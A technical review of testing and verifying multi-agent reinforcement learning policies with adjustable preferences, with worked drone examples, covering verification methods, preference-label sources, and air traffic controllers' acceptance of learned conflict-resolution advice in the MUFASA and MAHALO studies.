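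| Game and policy | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris, no weights | 0.13 | 5.68 | 0.65 |
| Tetris, with weights | 0.43 | 5.82 | 0.72 |
| Battle arena, no weights | 1.33 | 2.31 | 0.79 |
| Battle arena, with weights | 0.37 | 1.69 | 0.85 |
| Snake, no weights | 1.17 | 1.99 | 0.78 |
| Snake, with weights | 1.02 | 1.97 | 0.78 |

In the battle arena and in Snake, PPO, the policy that operators could not adjust, had the higher hypervolume and expected utility. Both scores partly measure how well a policy plays, and PPO often played better because it had to learn only one way of playing. A fourth score, sparsity, measures the gaps between outcomes. The adjustable policies did stand out on sparsity, but they had the worst scores because smaller gaps normally count as better.

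#### The rank-correlation test

The study's alternative looks directly at which weights led to which outcomes. For each goal, it ranks the test settings by their weight on that goal, ranks them again by the return they produced, and compares the two rankings using Spearman's correlation coefficient:

$$\rho^d = \frac{\text{cov}\big(R(W^d),\, R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\; \sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

Here $W^d$ is the list of weights on goal $d$, $V^d$ is the list of returns on that goal, and $R$ replaces each number with its rank. The covariance in the numerator is high when the two rankings rise together, and dividing by the standard deviations $\sigma$ keeps the result between −1 and 1. A value of 1 means a higher weight always brought a higher return on the goal, −1 means it always brought a lower return, and 0 means the rankings are uncorrelated.

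For example, suppose the drones make five flights with coverage weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and their coverage is 0.60, 0.64, 0.72, 0.70 and 0.88. Only the third and fourth flights are out of order, so $\rho$ is 0.9.

The results for MOPPO varied widely between goals:

| Game | Goal and correlation | Goal and correlation | Goal and correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Clear several lines at once: 0.87 | Drop pieces quickly: 0.73 | Rotate pieces: 0.70 |
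| Battle arena | Gain experience: 0.74 | Avoid dying: 0.52 | Destroy enemy towers: 0.06 |
| Snake | Avoid dying: 0.96 | Eat food: −0.16 | Eat other snakes' remains: −0.66 |

In Tetris, an operator could adjust all three goals. In the arena, the weight on towers had almost no effect. In Snake, raising the weight on eating remains led to less eating of remains, and the researchers suspect the reward's design is the cause.

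With only two goals, a negative correlation would prove a fault. If raising the weight on coverage lowered coverage, the policy could improve its weighted score at one of the two settings by behaving as it does at the other. With three goals, the other two weights also change between settings, so the cause is harder to isolate.

A policy can have a high correlation without giving operators fine control. In the earlier example with three outcomes, a perfectly trained policy chooses the quiet flight at coverage weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the wide flight at 0.7 and 0.9. Its correlation for coverage is 0.87, as high as the best result in Tetris, although changing the weight only switches between two flights. The correlation also uses only ranks, so a policy whose coverage rose with every increase in the weight, but only from 0.700 to 0.704 overall, would score 1. Developers should therefore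 show operators the outcomes at each setting as well as the correlation.

The researchers also started a Tetris game with the weights split equally between clearing lines and dropping pieces, then moved all the weight to rotating pieces mid-game. After a short delay, which they attribute to the network's memory, the policy rotated pieces much more often. This was a single demonstration, but changing the weights mid-game is close to what an operator would do during a shift.

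### What a test for teams would need

Snake and the battle arena involve many agents, but the study does not define a separate test for teams. A simple team test for the drones would be to give all three the same weights and correlate those weights with the team's coverage, energy use and time spent over houses.

The team's overall result may not reveal that one drone fails to respond to changes in the preference weights. To test drone C, for example, developers could change only the weights given to C, keep those of A and B fixed, and measure the effect on the team. A weak effect would not prove that C is faulty, because the weights describe the result wanted from the whole team, and C may have the same job under every setting. The operator should still know which drones will change course when the weights change.

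A team test would also have to cover late messages. If drone A is out of radio range when the operator changes priorities, it keeps flying with the old weights while B and C use the new ones. Each drone can have either the old or the new weights, which gives eight combinations, six of them mixed. If the drones always shared the same weights in training, the mixed combinations may never have come up, so developers should test whether the drones follow the corridor rule in all eight.

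Shared goals deserve particular attention because destroying towers, the only one of the arena's three goals whose reward all players shared, was also the one that hardly responded to its weight. Credit assignment may be a reason, but a single game isn't enough to establish that.

### Checking finished policies against rules

A rule such as "never two drones in one corridor" calls for different checks. A shield can block violations while the drones fly, but developers may also want to know whether the policy follows the rule without the shield. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) describes a wide range of methods for single agents and lists teams among the main open challenges.

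#### Model checking

A model checker is a program that examines every state a finite model can reach and calculates whether, or how often, a rule fails. *Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) applies this method to agents that act one after another. Starting from the initial state, the program queries the agent whose turn it is and adds to the model only the states that the chosen action can lead to. In a simplified Pokémon battle, this left 6,720 states to check, while a model with every possible action had over 31 million and ran out of memory. In a game where three agents collect coins, the method calculated a 36% chance of a collision.

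Gross assumes that every agent sees the full state. The three drones see only part of it, and they all move at once. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, handle both complications, but they check a simplified copy of the policy. Their simulated drones exchange messages while they look for three targets on a grid of 20 by 20 squares. The check has four steps:

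1. Record 100,000 decisions by the trained networks, and describe each situation with features such as the distance to the nearest target.
2. Fit a decision tree to each drone's decisions. For five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new situations.
3. Translate the trees into a model with a finite number of states.
4. Check the drones in pairs, with the behaviour of the others estimated from simulated flights, and add up the collision probabilities of all pairs.

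If the probabilities for each pair of drones are right, their sum may overstate the team's risk but cannot understate it. For five drones, the sum was 0.3% per episode, below the limit of 1%. In total, the trees met 16 of the 18 requirements, missing one for capturing all the targets in time and one for dividing up the roles.

The 2.1% of decisions where the trees and the networks differ weaken the guarantee considerably. In the worst case, every differing decision over an episode of 200 steps could lead to a collision, which gives the networks a limit of

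$$0.003 + 200 \times 0.021 \approx 4.2$$

A probability can never exceed 1, so this limit is useless. Farooq and Iqbal therefore ran the original networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. The proof applies only to the trees, so support for the result on the networks comes from these simulations.

The starting positions were random, so the result does not cover real drones that start close together, as they would if they took off from the same van. Adding up the risk for each pair also becomes too cautious as teams grow. Ten drones form 45 pairs, so a risk of 0.03% per pair adds up to 1.35%, which exceeds the 1% limit.

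#### Verifying the networks themselves

Other methods analyse the networks without a simplified copy. The simplest kind checks one decision at a time. Suppose drone A is in the corridor, B is at the entrance, and B's reading of A's position can be wrong by up to five metres. A program calculates limits for the network's outputs over this whole range of readings. If the score for waiting lies between 2.1 and 3.0 and the score for entering between 0.4 and 1.7, B will wait whatever the error. If the two ranges overlap, the result is inconclusive, and the program splits the readings into smaller ranges and tries again. In the worst case, the number of splits grows exponentially.

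Checking single decisions does not show where a series of them leads. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) follow small networks with memory through several time steps, for every starting position in a given area. They tested whether one agent in a team would reach a landmark and stay there. Computing time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and they tested at most nine. For the drones, nine steps would cover the first 90 seconds of a 20-minute flight.

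Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, settle for estimating how often a network takes a forbidden action. A network's decision depends on its memory, and many memory states could never arise in practice. In a small navigation task, random memory states led to a forbidden action 24% of the time, but an exact calculation gave 1.4%. Marzari and Marchesini therefore train a classifier to recognise memory states that can occur, and sample only from those.

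Another test involved two agents that should both push when they stand in front of a box. On the larger of two grids, the agents failed to push in 1.7% of the sampled memory states. The margin of error was 2.1 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the true figure could be anywhere from zero to almost 4%. This figure covers only memory states in one situation, so it doesn't measure what share of runs go wrong.

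This method checks each agent separately and uses the worst result. Marzari and colleagues say it is an open question when separate checks are enough to show that a team is safe. They are not enough for the corridor rule as it stands, because the rule concerns two drones at once. With a contract like those in the previous section, developers could check each drone against its own part of the contract.

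#### Statistical testing

The third approach is to run the trained team many times and count violations. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) do this in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* for teams in which each agent has its own rule. They fix the joint policy, run new episodes and calculate bounds on how often each agent's rule holds. The bounds apply to all agents at once, and the method needs no model of the environment. They tested it on eight small games.

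Suppose the drones complete 300 independent simulated flights without breaking the corridor rule. If the true violation rate per flight is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1 - p)^{300}$$

With $p$ = 1%, this is 0.049. A rate above 1% would therefore produce a clean record less than 5% of the time, so developers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is at most about 1%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the rate after $n$ clean runs is about $3/n$. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean flights. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million, or a million hours of simulated flying.

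Estimating a rate that is not close to zero takes more runs. Marzari and Marchesini use a general formula for the number of samples $N$ needed for a margin of error $\epsilon$ with confidence $1 - \delta$:

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

A margin of error of one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 samples, and a margin one-tenth as large requires a hundred times as many.

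The 1% limit holds only for the test conditions, so the simulator has to produce wind, faults and starting positions as often as they occur in reality. The limit is also unreliable if developers keep testing new versions until one passes. A policy with a true violation rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing without a violation, so if developers test 20 such policies, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass.

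Adjustable weights require more test flights, because 300 clean flights with one setting are not evidence about another. Flying 300 times with each of 81 weight settings, the number Hu and colleagues used to train MO-MIX, would take 24,300 flights. To be 95% confident about all 81 limits at once, developers would need about 740 clean flights per setting, or almost 60,000 in total. Drawing the weights at random for each flight would require fewer flights, but it would limit only the average rate across settings and could miss a single dangerous setting.

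Random flights are also an inefficient way to find failures. Gross and colleagues choose starting situations in which the agents' predictions of the team's return differ. If one agent predicts a return of 100 and its teammate only 20, at least one prediction is wrong, and the agents may not coordinate well. The comparison takes one calculation per agent and no simulation. In most of the configurations they tested, across four environments, it exposed more failures than random selection or a genetic search. The method compares predictions only at the start of an episode, so it misses differences that arise later. Because it selects difficult cases, the share of its test runs that fail is not an estimate of the violation rate.

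#### How large a team each method has handled

The table gives the largest team in each of these studies from 2025 and 2026.

| Method | Study | Largest team | Extent of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model checking, agents taking turns | Gross | 100 agents | 100 states |
| Model checking of decision trees | Farooq and Iqbal | 7 drones | 9.87 million states, in 3 hours 46 minutes |
| Verification of networks over time | Hosseini and colleagues | 4 agents | 9 time steps |
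| Estimate over memory states | Marzari and Marchesini | 2 agents | 20 × 20 grid, one situation |
| Statistical testing of the networks | Farooq and Iqbal | 7 drones | Up to 200 steps per episode |

A model with more agents can have fewer states. The game with 100 agents was so simple that its model had only one state per agent, whereas the model of seven drones on a grid had almost ten million states. Of these methods, statistical testing works best for larger teams and longer flights because it needs only a simulator, but it can never prove that a violation is impossible.

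### Who supplies the judgements

All these checks assume that someone has written down the rule or can measure the goal. When the preference comes from comparisons, the test needs a judge, which in most research on teams is a script or a language model.

A typical script picks whichever recording has the higher true reward. Unlike a person's choices, its choices are not affected by fatigue, changes of mind or anything else outside the reward. Muslimani and Taylor accept such simulated teachers as an efficient and controlled way to run experiments, but argue that tests with real people are essential. They cite 2024 work by Metcalf and colleagues, who found that preference-learning algorithms produced different results with simulated feedback than with human feedback. An algorithm that performs best with scripted feedback may therefore not be the best choice for an operator.

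The evidence is more indirect when language models judge the teams. The tests of MARS-RA compared the models' answers with a measure computed by a hand-written script, and Bui and colleagues judged GPT-4o's labels by how many battles the trained teams won. Neither test measured how often a model would agree with a human operator, such as a grid dispatcher or an air traffic controller.

Scripts are useful because they make experiments repeatable. Muslimani and Taylor proposed a method for reducing the number of labels that reward learning needs, and tested it with four preference-based algorithms on nine simulated robot tasks. They trained each of the 36 combinations of algorithm and task five times with the method and five times without it, for a total of 360 runs. The method significantly improved learning in 23 of the combinations and never significantly harmed it. Having people label all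 those runs would have been impractical, and differences between labellers would have made the comparison harder to interpret. The researchers ran a separate study of human feedback with 16 people. All of this work involved single agents.

A script that labels pairs of recordings can reasonably be used to test whether an algorithm recovers a known preference, but not whether that preference matches the operator's. Suppose the script always chooses the quieter of two drone flights, while the operator prefers the quieter flight only if the team inspects at least 28 pylons. If their choices match on 80% of pairs, a reward model that copies the script perfectly will still contradict the operator on one pair in five, even though it scores 100% accuracy when tested on the script's labels.

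The operator could check the script's labels by labeling some of the same pairs. If the two agreed on 80 out of 100, the true level of agreement would probably be between about 72% and 88%. This estimate is rough, but it would take the operator an afternoon to produce instead of weeks.

### Why an accurate reward model is not enough

Even a reward model that matches the operator's labels can produce a policy that the operator dislikes. In Kim and colleagues' boat study, the reward model was almost perfectly accurate on risky crossings, yet the fine-tuned boats satisfied the operator's preference about such crossings less than half the time.

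Developers measure a reward model's accuracy on recorded behaviour, but training then changes the behaviour, so a model that scored well can still produce a policy that doesn't follow the operators' preference. Marzari and colleagues point out that a policy shapes the situations it encounters instead of facing a fixed set. Suppose a reward model for drones correctly ranks 990 of 1,000 pairs of recorded flights, and all ten mistakes involve drones that hover behind a school, which the model rates too highly. Such flights are rare in the recordings, so they barely affect accuracy. But training searches for the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, so the trained drones may spend much of their time behind the school.

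Accuracy also measures only which recording the model rates higher, not by how much. If the model always prefers the quieter flight, but by only 0.01, and each extra pylon adds 0.025 to the reward, the drones will accept a good deal more noise for one more pylon. Even with a correct reward, training still involves credit assignment and may stop at a mediocre joint policy.

Developers have to test the finished policy as well as the reward model. They can record new flights by the trained team and ask the operator to compare them with flights from before training. If the operator prefers the old flights, either the reward model is wrong about the new behaviour or training did not follow the reward model. Checking which flights the reward model rates higher would show which. For a policy with adjustable weights, the operator could also watch pairs of flights without knowing the settings and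 say which one put more weight on quiet. If the operator cannot tell, the weights have little practical use, even if the rank correlation is high.

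## What air traffic controllers accept from a learned adviser

A policy can pass every check and still go unused because operators dislike what it proposes. Researchers have studied this problem with working air traffic controllers, using advisories, which are actions that the system proposes and the operator may accept, change or reject. The two main experiments, MUFASA and MAHALO, tested advisories on conflicts between two aircraft and did not test multi-agent policies.

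Two aircraft are in conflict when they are on course to come closer than the rules allow. At cruising altitude, this usually means within five nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. If aircraft A and B are on crossing courses, a controller can send A behind B, send B behind A, or turn both slightly. All of these can be safe, so a controller may reject a safe advisory because they had a different solution in mind.

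Westin (2017), in *Strategic Conformance*, attributes the failure of several earlier advisers to poor acceptance, which arose partly because computers and controllers solve conflicts differently. An algorithm may look for the shortest route, while a controller prefers courses that clearly diverge. This difference led to the hypothesis that controllers are more willing to accept solutions like their own. Conformance is how closely a system's solution matches the one the operator would have chosen. Acceptability is operators' willingness to use the system, and researchers measure it by how operators respond to the system's proposals and how they rate them.

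### Controllers judging their own solutions

The hypothesis is hard to test with a real adviser. If controllers reject its advice, the reason may just be that the algorithm failed to imitate them. The MUFASA project avoided this problem by not using an algorithm.

Sixteen controllers at Shannon in Ireland solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenarios. They met the same conflict four times without knowing it, because the researchers had rotated the map and renamed the entry and exit points. In a later session, the controllers received advisories that they believed came from automation. Some were replays of their own earlier solutions, and others were a colleague's safe but clearly different solutions to the same conflicts.

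The controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues', agreed with them more and responded to them faster. This is good evidence that conformance matters. However, the researchers deliberately chose colleagues' solutions that contrasted with the controllers' own, so the test does not show how much a small difference would matter. The controllers were also fairly inexperienced, averaging two and a half years in the job.

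The controllers still rejected 61 of 256 of their own solutions, or 23.8%, according to TU Delft's project page *MUFASA 2*. Three possible reasons were that the controllers distrusted automation, that the display hid the point of the advice, and that they did not solve the same conflict the same way each time. Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined all three in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees.

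In a test for distrust, five experienced controllers were told that some advisories came from a colleague and others from a computer. They accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so their decisions showed no sign of bias. In a questionnaire, however, they rated the supposedly human solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the two sources had proposed identical solutions. Two controllers also said they had accepted advisories they disagreed with. A high acceptance rate can therefore hide disagreement, which is a reason to collect ratings too.

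The nine trainees found one of the two displays easier to understand, but it did not change how often they accepted advice. They accepted 14 of 18 advisories in their own style and 12 of 18 in a colleague's. This is consistent with MUFASA, but a difference of two advisories could easily be chance.

Inconsistency is the most plausible of the three explanations. When each of the 14 controllers solved the same conflict four times, seven consistently steered their chosen aircraft behind the other one, four consistently steered it in front, and three did each twice. They were less consistent about details, and only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers also described their habits inaccurately. Seven consistently had aircraft A pass behind B, but when the researchers later asked for preferred solutions, nobody named that one and four named the opposite.

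The replays may also have matched the controllers in the wrong respect. A controller who cares only about passing behind the other aircraft might reject a replay that passes in front, even if it turns the usual aircraft in the usual direction. Westin and colleagues also mention that some of the solutions MUFASA treated as a controller's own were averages of that controller's earlier attempts rather than exact copies.

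### How MAHALO tested learned advice

The EU-funded MAHALO project replaced the replays with computer models. Before the trials, Nunes, Borst and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Human-interpretable Input for Machine Learning in Tactical Air Traffic Control* that the team expected controllers to accept personalised advice more readily than optimised advice, and expected fuller explanations to raise acceptance too.

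Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* (2022), describe the experiment, which took place in Italy and Sweden and had three steps:

1. Each controller solved 36 conflicts by hand, made up of six scenarios repeated six times.
2. The researchers used these solutions to build personal and group advisers. They trained a third, optimised adviser without them.
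3. Four to six weeks later, the controllers supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic. It also proposed a change of heading for two of the earlier conflicts. The aircraft's paths crossed at 68 degrees in one and at 134 degrees in the other.

The personal adviser proposed what the individual controller tended to do. The group adviser was a neural network trained on many controllers' solutions. The optimised adviser used a standard conflict-solving algorithm, tuned with reinforcement learning to keep aircraft apart while adding little to their routes.

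Each adviser appeared with three levels of explanation. At the lowest level, controllers saw only a line showing the proposed heading. The middle level added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would cause a conflict. The highest level added a short text, which included the adviser's target distance between the aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations of the three advisers and three levels for both conflicts.

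The researchers recorded seven measures:

- Acceptance: whether the controller took the advice as given, nudged the heading, turned the aircraft the other way or changed its altitude instead. In Sweden, controllers could also reject the advice and turn to the other aircraft.
- Agreement: a rating from 0 to 100.
- Similarity: a rating from 1 to 6 of whether the system had solved the conflict as the controller would have.
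- Understanding: a rating from 1 to 6 of whether the controller could see why the system had suggested the solution.
- Workload: a rating from 0 to 100.
- Response time: the seconds from the appearance of the advice to the controller's decision.
- Change in separation: the difference between the distance the advice aimed for and the distance after the controller's changes.

Project documents give different numbers of participants. Westin and colleagues report 34 controllers but excluded two with faulty data, leaving 32 in the analysis (18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden). *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) gives 35 in its abstract and 36 in its main text, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) also gives 36.

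The figure of 36 controllers probably refers to the first session. The group models used 720 solutions from Italy and 576 from Sweden. At 36 solutions per controller, that makes 20 Italian and 16 Swedish controllers. A project news item, MAHALO's *SIM2B data collection completed* (2022), also mentions 16 in Sweden. If so, two of the 36 controllers may have missed the main experiment. The figure of 35 has no similar explanation and may be a mistake.

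### No adviser won everywhere

The table shows where the researchers found a statistically significant overall difference. A dash means they found none.

| Measure | Italy, 68° | Italy, 134° | Sweden, 68° | Sweden, 134° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Optimised mostly taken as given, others nudged | – | Personal mostly taken as given, others often changed | Personal and group mostly taken as given, optimised often changed |
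| Agreement | Optimised highest | Depended on the explanation | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
| Similarity | Optimised highest | – | Personal and optimised above group | Personal and group above optimised |
| Understanding | – | – | Group lowest | Optimised lowest |
| Workload | – | Lowest with personal | – | – |
| Response time | – | – | Faster with personal than with group | – |
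| Change in separation | Smallest with optimised | – | Smallest with personal | Largest with optimised |

Some entries are weaker evidence than they appear. The overall test was significant for understanding and workload, but no two advisers differed reliably in pairwise comparisons. The tests of acceptance, similarity and understanding compared all nine combinations of adviser and explanation at once, so they do not separate the effects of the two.

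Personal advice was among the best-liked in both Swedish conflicts, but in the first Italian one controllers clearly preferred the optimised advice. On average, they changed its separation by only 0.54 nautical miles, compared with 1.62 for the personal advice. CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the official summary of the project, reports that personalisation had an effect but "not in a uniform direction". The paper itself concludes that the study demonstrated the benefits of personalisation, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

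The similarity ratings make the Italian result look less damaging to the original hypothesis. Italian controllers rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the advice that was meant to imitate them. In all three conflicts where the advisers' average agreement ratings differed, controllers agreed most with the advice they rated most like their own solution. However, they gave both ratings at the same time, so liking a piece of advice may have led them to rate it as more like their own.

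The evidence that the adviser reduces workload is slight. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research body behind the project, lists lower perceived workload among the project's benefits. But only one of the four conflicts showed an effect, with a p-value of 0.044. Even if the adviser made no difference, four independent tests would have a 19% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. CORDIS also warns that an adviser can add work, because the controller has to assess the proposal and compare it with their own plan.

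More detailed explanations had no significant main effect on any measure, though the trend was negative. In the second Italian conflict, more explanation raised agreement with the group advice but lowered it with the personal and optimised advice. The text described the adviser's aim but not why that was better than the alternatives, so MAHALO did not test whether controllers would change their minds if given a good argument.

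Another European project, ARTIMATION, tried other kinds of explanation with 11 controllers and 10 students, who saw a solution by itself, with a heat map of possible solutions, or with a story-like account of the data. Cocchioni and colleagues report that the controllers were less optimistic than the students that the visual explanations would improve performance, and thought explanation would be more useful for planning than for urgent decisions.

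### How far apart the aircraft should pass

Westin and colleagues attribute the mixed results mainly to differences in how much distance controllers like to leave between aircraft. In the first session, controllers' average distances tended to form two clusters, so the researchers split the controllers at each site into two equal groups by how close their usual distance was to the optimised adviser's target.

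The group with the closer match generally responded better to the optimised advice. In the second Italian conflict, with the fullest explanation, half of this group left the advised distance unchanged, while the median change in the other group was 2.57 nautical miles. In the second Swedish conflict, the median change was 1.05 nautical miles in the group with the closer match and 3.24 in the other.

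This account also explains why more information could lower agreement. Suppose a controller likes to leave seven miles between aircraft and the adviser aims for ten and a half. The controller may not notice the difference if the screen shows only a line, but will notice and correct it if the screen also states the target distance. The same text would reassure a controller who likes ten miles. Explanation thus helps controllers judge whether the advice suits them, and they may well decide that it doesn't.

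The first Italian conflict fits this pattern especially well. Controllers whose preference was further from the target agreed with the optimised advice more than the other controllers did when both groups saw only the line. They agreed with it less than the others when both groups saw the full explanation, but that difference was not significant.

The researchers split the groups this way after noticing the pattern in their data, so the result is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. Each group had only seven or nine people, and in the second Italian conflict the groups barely differed in distance: the closer group was within 1.0 mile of the target and the other started at 1.1. Seven measures, three levels of explanation and four conflicts gave 84 possible comparisons, of which about four would be significant by chance. The paper reports eleven, ten of them favouring the closer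 group. That is more than we would expect by chance, but settling the question would take a new experiment that deliberately varies the target distance.

### What the three advisers really were

The researchers built the personal advisers by hand, by looking for a pattern in each controller's six solutions to a conflict. They had meant to train a model for each controller, but 36 solutions were too few. The network had to choose between 16 ranges of heading change, which left just over two examples for each range. A few controllers had solved the conflict almost identically every time, but most had varied the aircraft, the direction of the turn or the distance, so their "personal" advice was a guess at a habit they may not have had.

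The optimised adviser differed between the two countries because the researchers gave its learning algorithm different options. In Italy, it aimed for a separation of 6.6 miles in one conflict and 7.7 in the other, and gave its advice 20 seconds into the scenario. In Sweden, it aimed for more than ten miles, about twice the legal minimum, and gave its advice after 96 to 114 seconds. The Swedish controllers may therefore have responded less favourably because the advice came late and kept aircraft far apart, so their response is weak evidence about national differences or optimised advice in general.

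The group adviser also differed between the two countries. In Italy it learned only from Italian solutions, while in Sweden it learned from both countries' solutions, 56% of which were Italian. It did worst in the first Swedish conflict, where it may partly have been proposing another control centre's habits, but controllers liked it in the second. Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that imitating a group brings no added benefit, which is hard to reconcile with the second result.

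All three advisers proposed a single turn by one aircraft. CORDIS points out that this did not suit controllers who prefer to turn both aircraft a little. The advisers also could not propose a change of altitude, although Nunes and colleagues describe this as the most common solution at cruising altitude. For some controllers, none of the nine combinations could offer their usual solution. Because controllers had only three hours to spare, the main experiment covered just two conflicts, each between two aircraft at the same altitude.

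### Why controllers are hard to imitate

A controller may solve the same conflict differently from day to day, which makes a model of that controller unreliable. Colleagues with the same training and job may also have different habits, so a single model of the group would be unrepresentative.

Averaging makes the second problem worse. A group model that averages equal numbers of 15-degree left and right turns proposes no turn at all, just as a drone that averages left and right turns around a church tower flies into it. Similarly, if half the group leaves a distance of six miles and the other half ten, the average is eight, which nobody uses.

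A model that chooses between categories, like MAHALO's, avoids the impossible average, but it still has to choose one, and half of the controllers will disagree with it. It can also propose a solution that few controllers use if it predicts the parts separately. Suppose controllers make a large right turn 45% of the time, a small left turn 40% of the time and a small right turn 15% of the time. Right is the more common direction, at 60%, and small is the more common size, at 55%, so a model that predicts direction and size independently would propose a small right turn, the rarest of the three.

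Van Rooijen, Ellerbroek and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal automation for air traffic control using convolutional neural networks*, used three networks of this kind to predict the type, direction and size of a manoeuvre. They tested individual models on 12 novices who had some familiarity with air traffic control but no experience of it. Each completed four simulator runs. The networks learned from images of the first three runs, which showed the safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and then predicted the novice's choices in the fourth.

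The individual models predicted these choices significantly better than general models trained on everyone's data. They also worked better for more consistent novices. However, the networks had partly memorised their training examples. On a scale from −1 to 1, most scored above 0.95 on their training data but lower on new data.

The study shows that people have individual styles that a network can partly learn. But it measured only prediction, and a novice might reject a correctly predicted solution, as MUFASA's controllers rejected their own solutions. Novices may also differ from professionals. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) describes an experiment in which undergraduates with three hours of training used speed changes 19% of the time, although professionals rarely use them.

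More data would help, but controllers' time is scarce. According to the survey, Guleria and colleagues recorded over 570 conflict scenarios from two controllers to train two personal models, and those models predicted only changes of heading. In earlier work, Regtuit and colleagues grouped similar solutions to try to separate a controller's main strategy from occasional departures. When they told a test participant to switch between three strategies, the method found all three. Grouping solutions before training would also keep left and right turns from cancelling each other out.

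### Copying habits or improving on them

The strongest practical argument for conformance is that it could help when a new system is introduced. Controllers may need to use an adviser before they trust it, but be unwilling to use it until then. Advice that looks familiar could make them willing to try it. The faster responses in MUFASA suggest that such advice also takes less time to assess.

But a system that imitates controllers also copies their weaker solutions. Suppose an aircraft has to leave its route and rejoin it 40 nautical miles further on. Flying out and back at 15 degrees to the route adds 1.4 miles, while 30 degrees adds 6.2. If 15 degrees is enough for safety, an adviser that copies a controller's habit of turning 30 degrees adds almost five unnecessary miles each time. MAHALO did not report how much efficiency was lost by following the personal advice, so its results cannot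 show whether the gain in acceptance justified the loss.

Controllers may also trust familiar advice too much. Westin warns that conformance can raise trust whether or not the system performs well. The 2025 survey notes that research on air traffic advisers has hardly considered this risk. A controller who recognises their own style in a proposal may check it less carefully and fail to notice when their usual solution is unsafe.

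Advice tailored to one controller can also cause difficulties for colleagues. Controllers hand traffic over to one another, and whoever takes over has to understand what the previous controller was doing and why. Westin and colleagues point out that this favours common procedures over individual styles. Advice does not need to be personalised where controllers already agree. Nearly all of them try to issue few instructions, for example, so Carvell and colleagues could build this preference into a single set of commands in 2026 without modelling any individual.

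The MAHALO researchers reject pure imitation as a goal. In their guidelines, Cocchioni and colleagues recommend optimising the solution and adapting it to the controller where feasible. If the system goes against the controller's preference, it should explain why its solution is better.

One way to do this is to let controllers adjust a few settings. Preferred separation distance is the strongest candidate, since it seemed to matter most in MAHALO. A controller could ask for at least eight miles, and the system would look for the most efficient solution that provides them. This needs far less data than a model of the whole person, and the controller can see and change the preferences the system uses. Aircraft choice might be a second setting, although it appeared to matter only to some controllers. The legal minimum separation would apply whatever the settings.

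The survey describes a different compromise by Guleria and colleagues. Their system generates several advisories between the controller's usual solution and the one with the shortest travel time, scores each for conformance and efficiency, and picks the one with the highest weighted sum. Suppose the controller's usual turn scores 1.0 for conformance and 0.4 for efficiency, the fastest solution scores 0.4 and 1.0, and a turn in between scores 0.8 on both. With equal weights, the totals are 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80, so the system proposes the turn in between. With a weight of 0.9 on conformance, the usual turn wins with 0.94.

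Controllers most liked the advice closest to their own style. They liked the balanced advice almost as much, and the purely optimised advice less. This suggests that an adviser can improve on a controller's habits without losing much acceptance. The method needs a safeguard for cases where the usual and the fastest solutions turn the aircraft in opposite directions, because a turn halfway between them may leave it on its original heading.

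Both Westin and colleagues and the survey suggest changing the compromise over time, starting with familiar advice and moving gradually towards more efficient solutions as trust grows. No experiment has yet followed controllers for long enough to see whether this works. The approach would also use controllers' trust in familiar advice to get them to accept less familiar advice, so they should at least know that the advice is changing.

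Experience may affect how much conformance a controller wants. In another test by Guleria and colleagues, an experienced controller accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. A controller with less radar experience sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. The test compared only two people, so the difference could be due to personality, but it suggests developers should not rely on trainees to predict what senior staff will accept.

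The survey covers 16 papers from 2015 to 2024 and concludes that individually personalised advice tends to have the highest acceptance rates. The evidence for learned personal models is weaker than this suggests, because MUFASA used replays and MAHALO built its personal advisers by hand. According to the survey, most of the research also uses isolated, artificial conflicts, and the proposed solutions don't change as a real conflict develops.

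### From two aircraft to a team

In both MUFASA and MAHALO, controllers judged one manoeuvre at a time. A multi-agent policy would direct many aircraft at once and keep adjusting their courses, so a controller would have to judge a whole pattern of traffic. Acceptance of single manoeuvres may be a poor predictor of whether controllers would accept the whole pattern. MUFASA's controllers accepted 76% of their own solutions. If a joint plan contained five manoeuvres, each with a 76% chance of acceptance, and the controller judged each independently, the chance of accepting all five would be about 25%.

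Conformance is also harder to define for a team. Tran and colleagues could reward their conflict solver for resembling a controller because the controller had already solved hundreds of similar conflicts. An operator of three drones may never have flown all three at once, and so may have no usual solution for the joint policy to match. The operator could still have firm views on the result, or on how each drone should behave.

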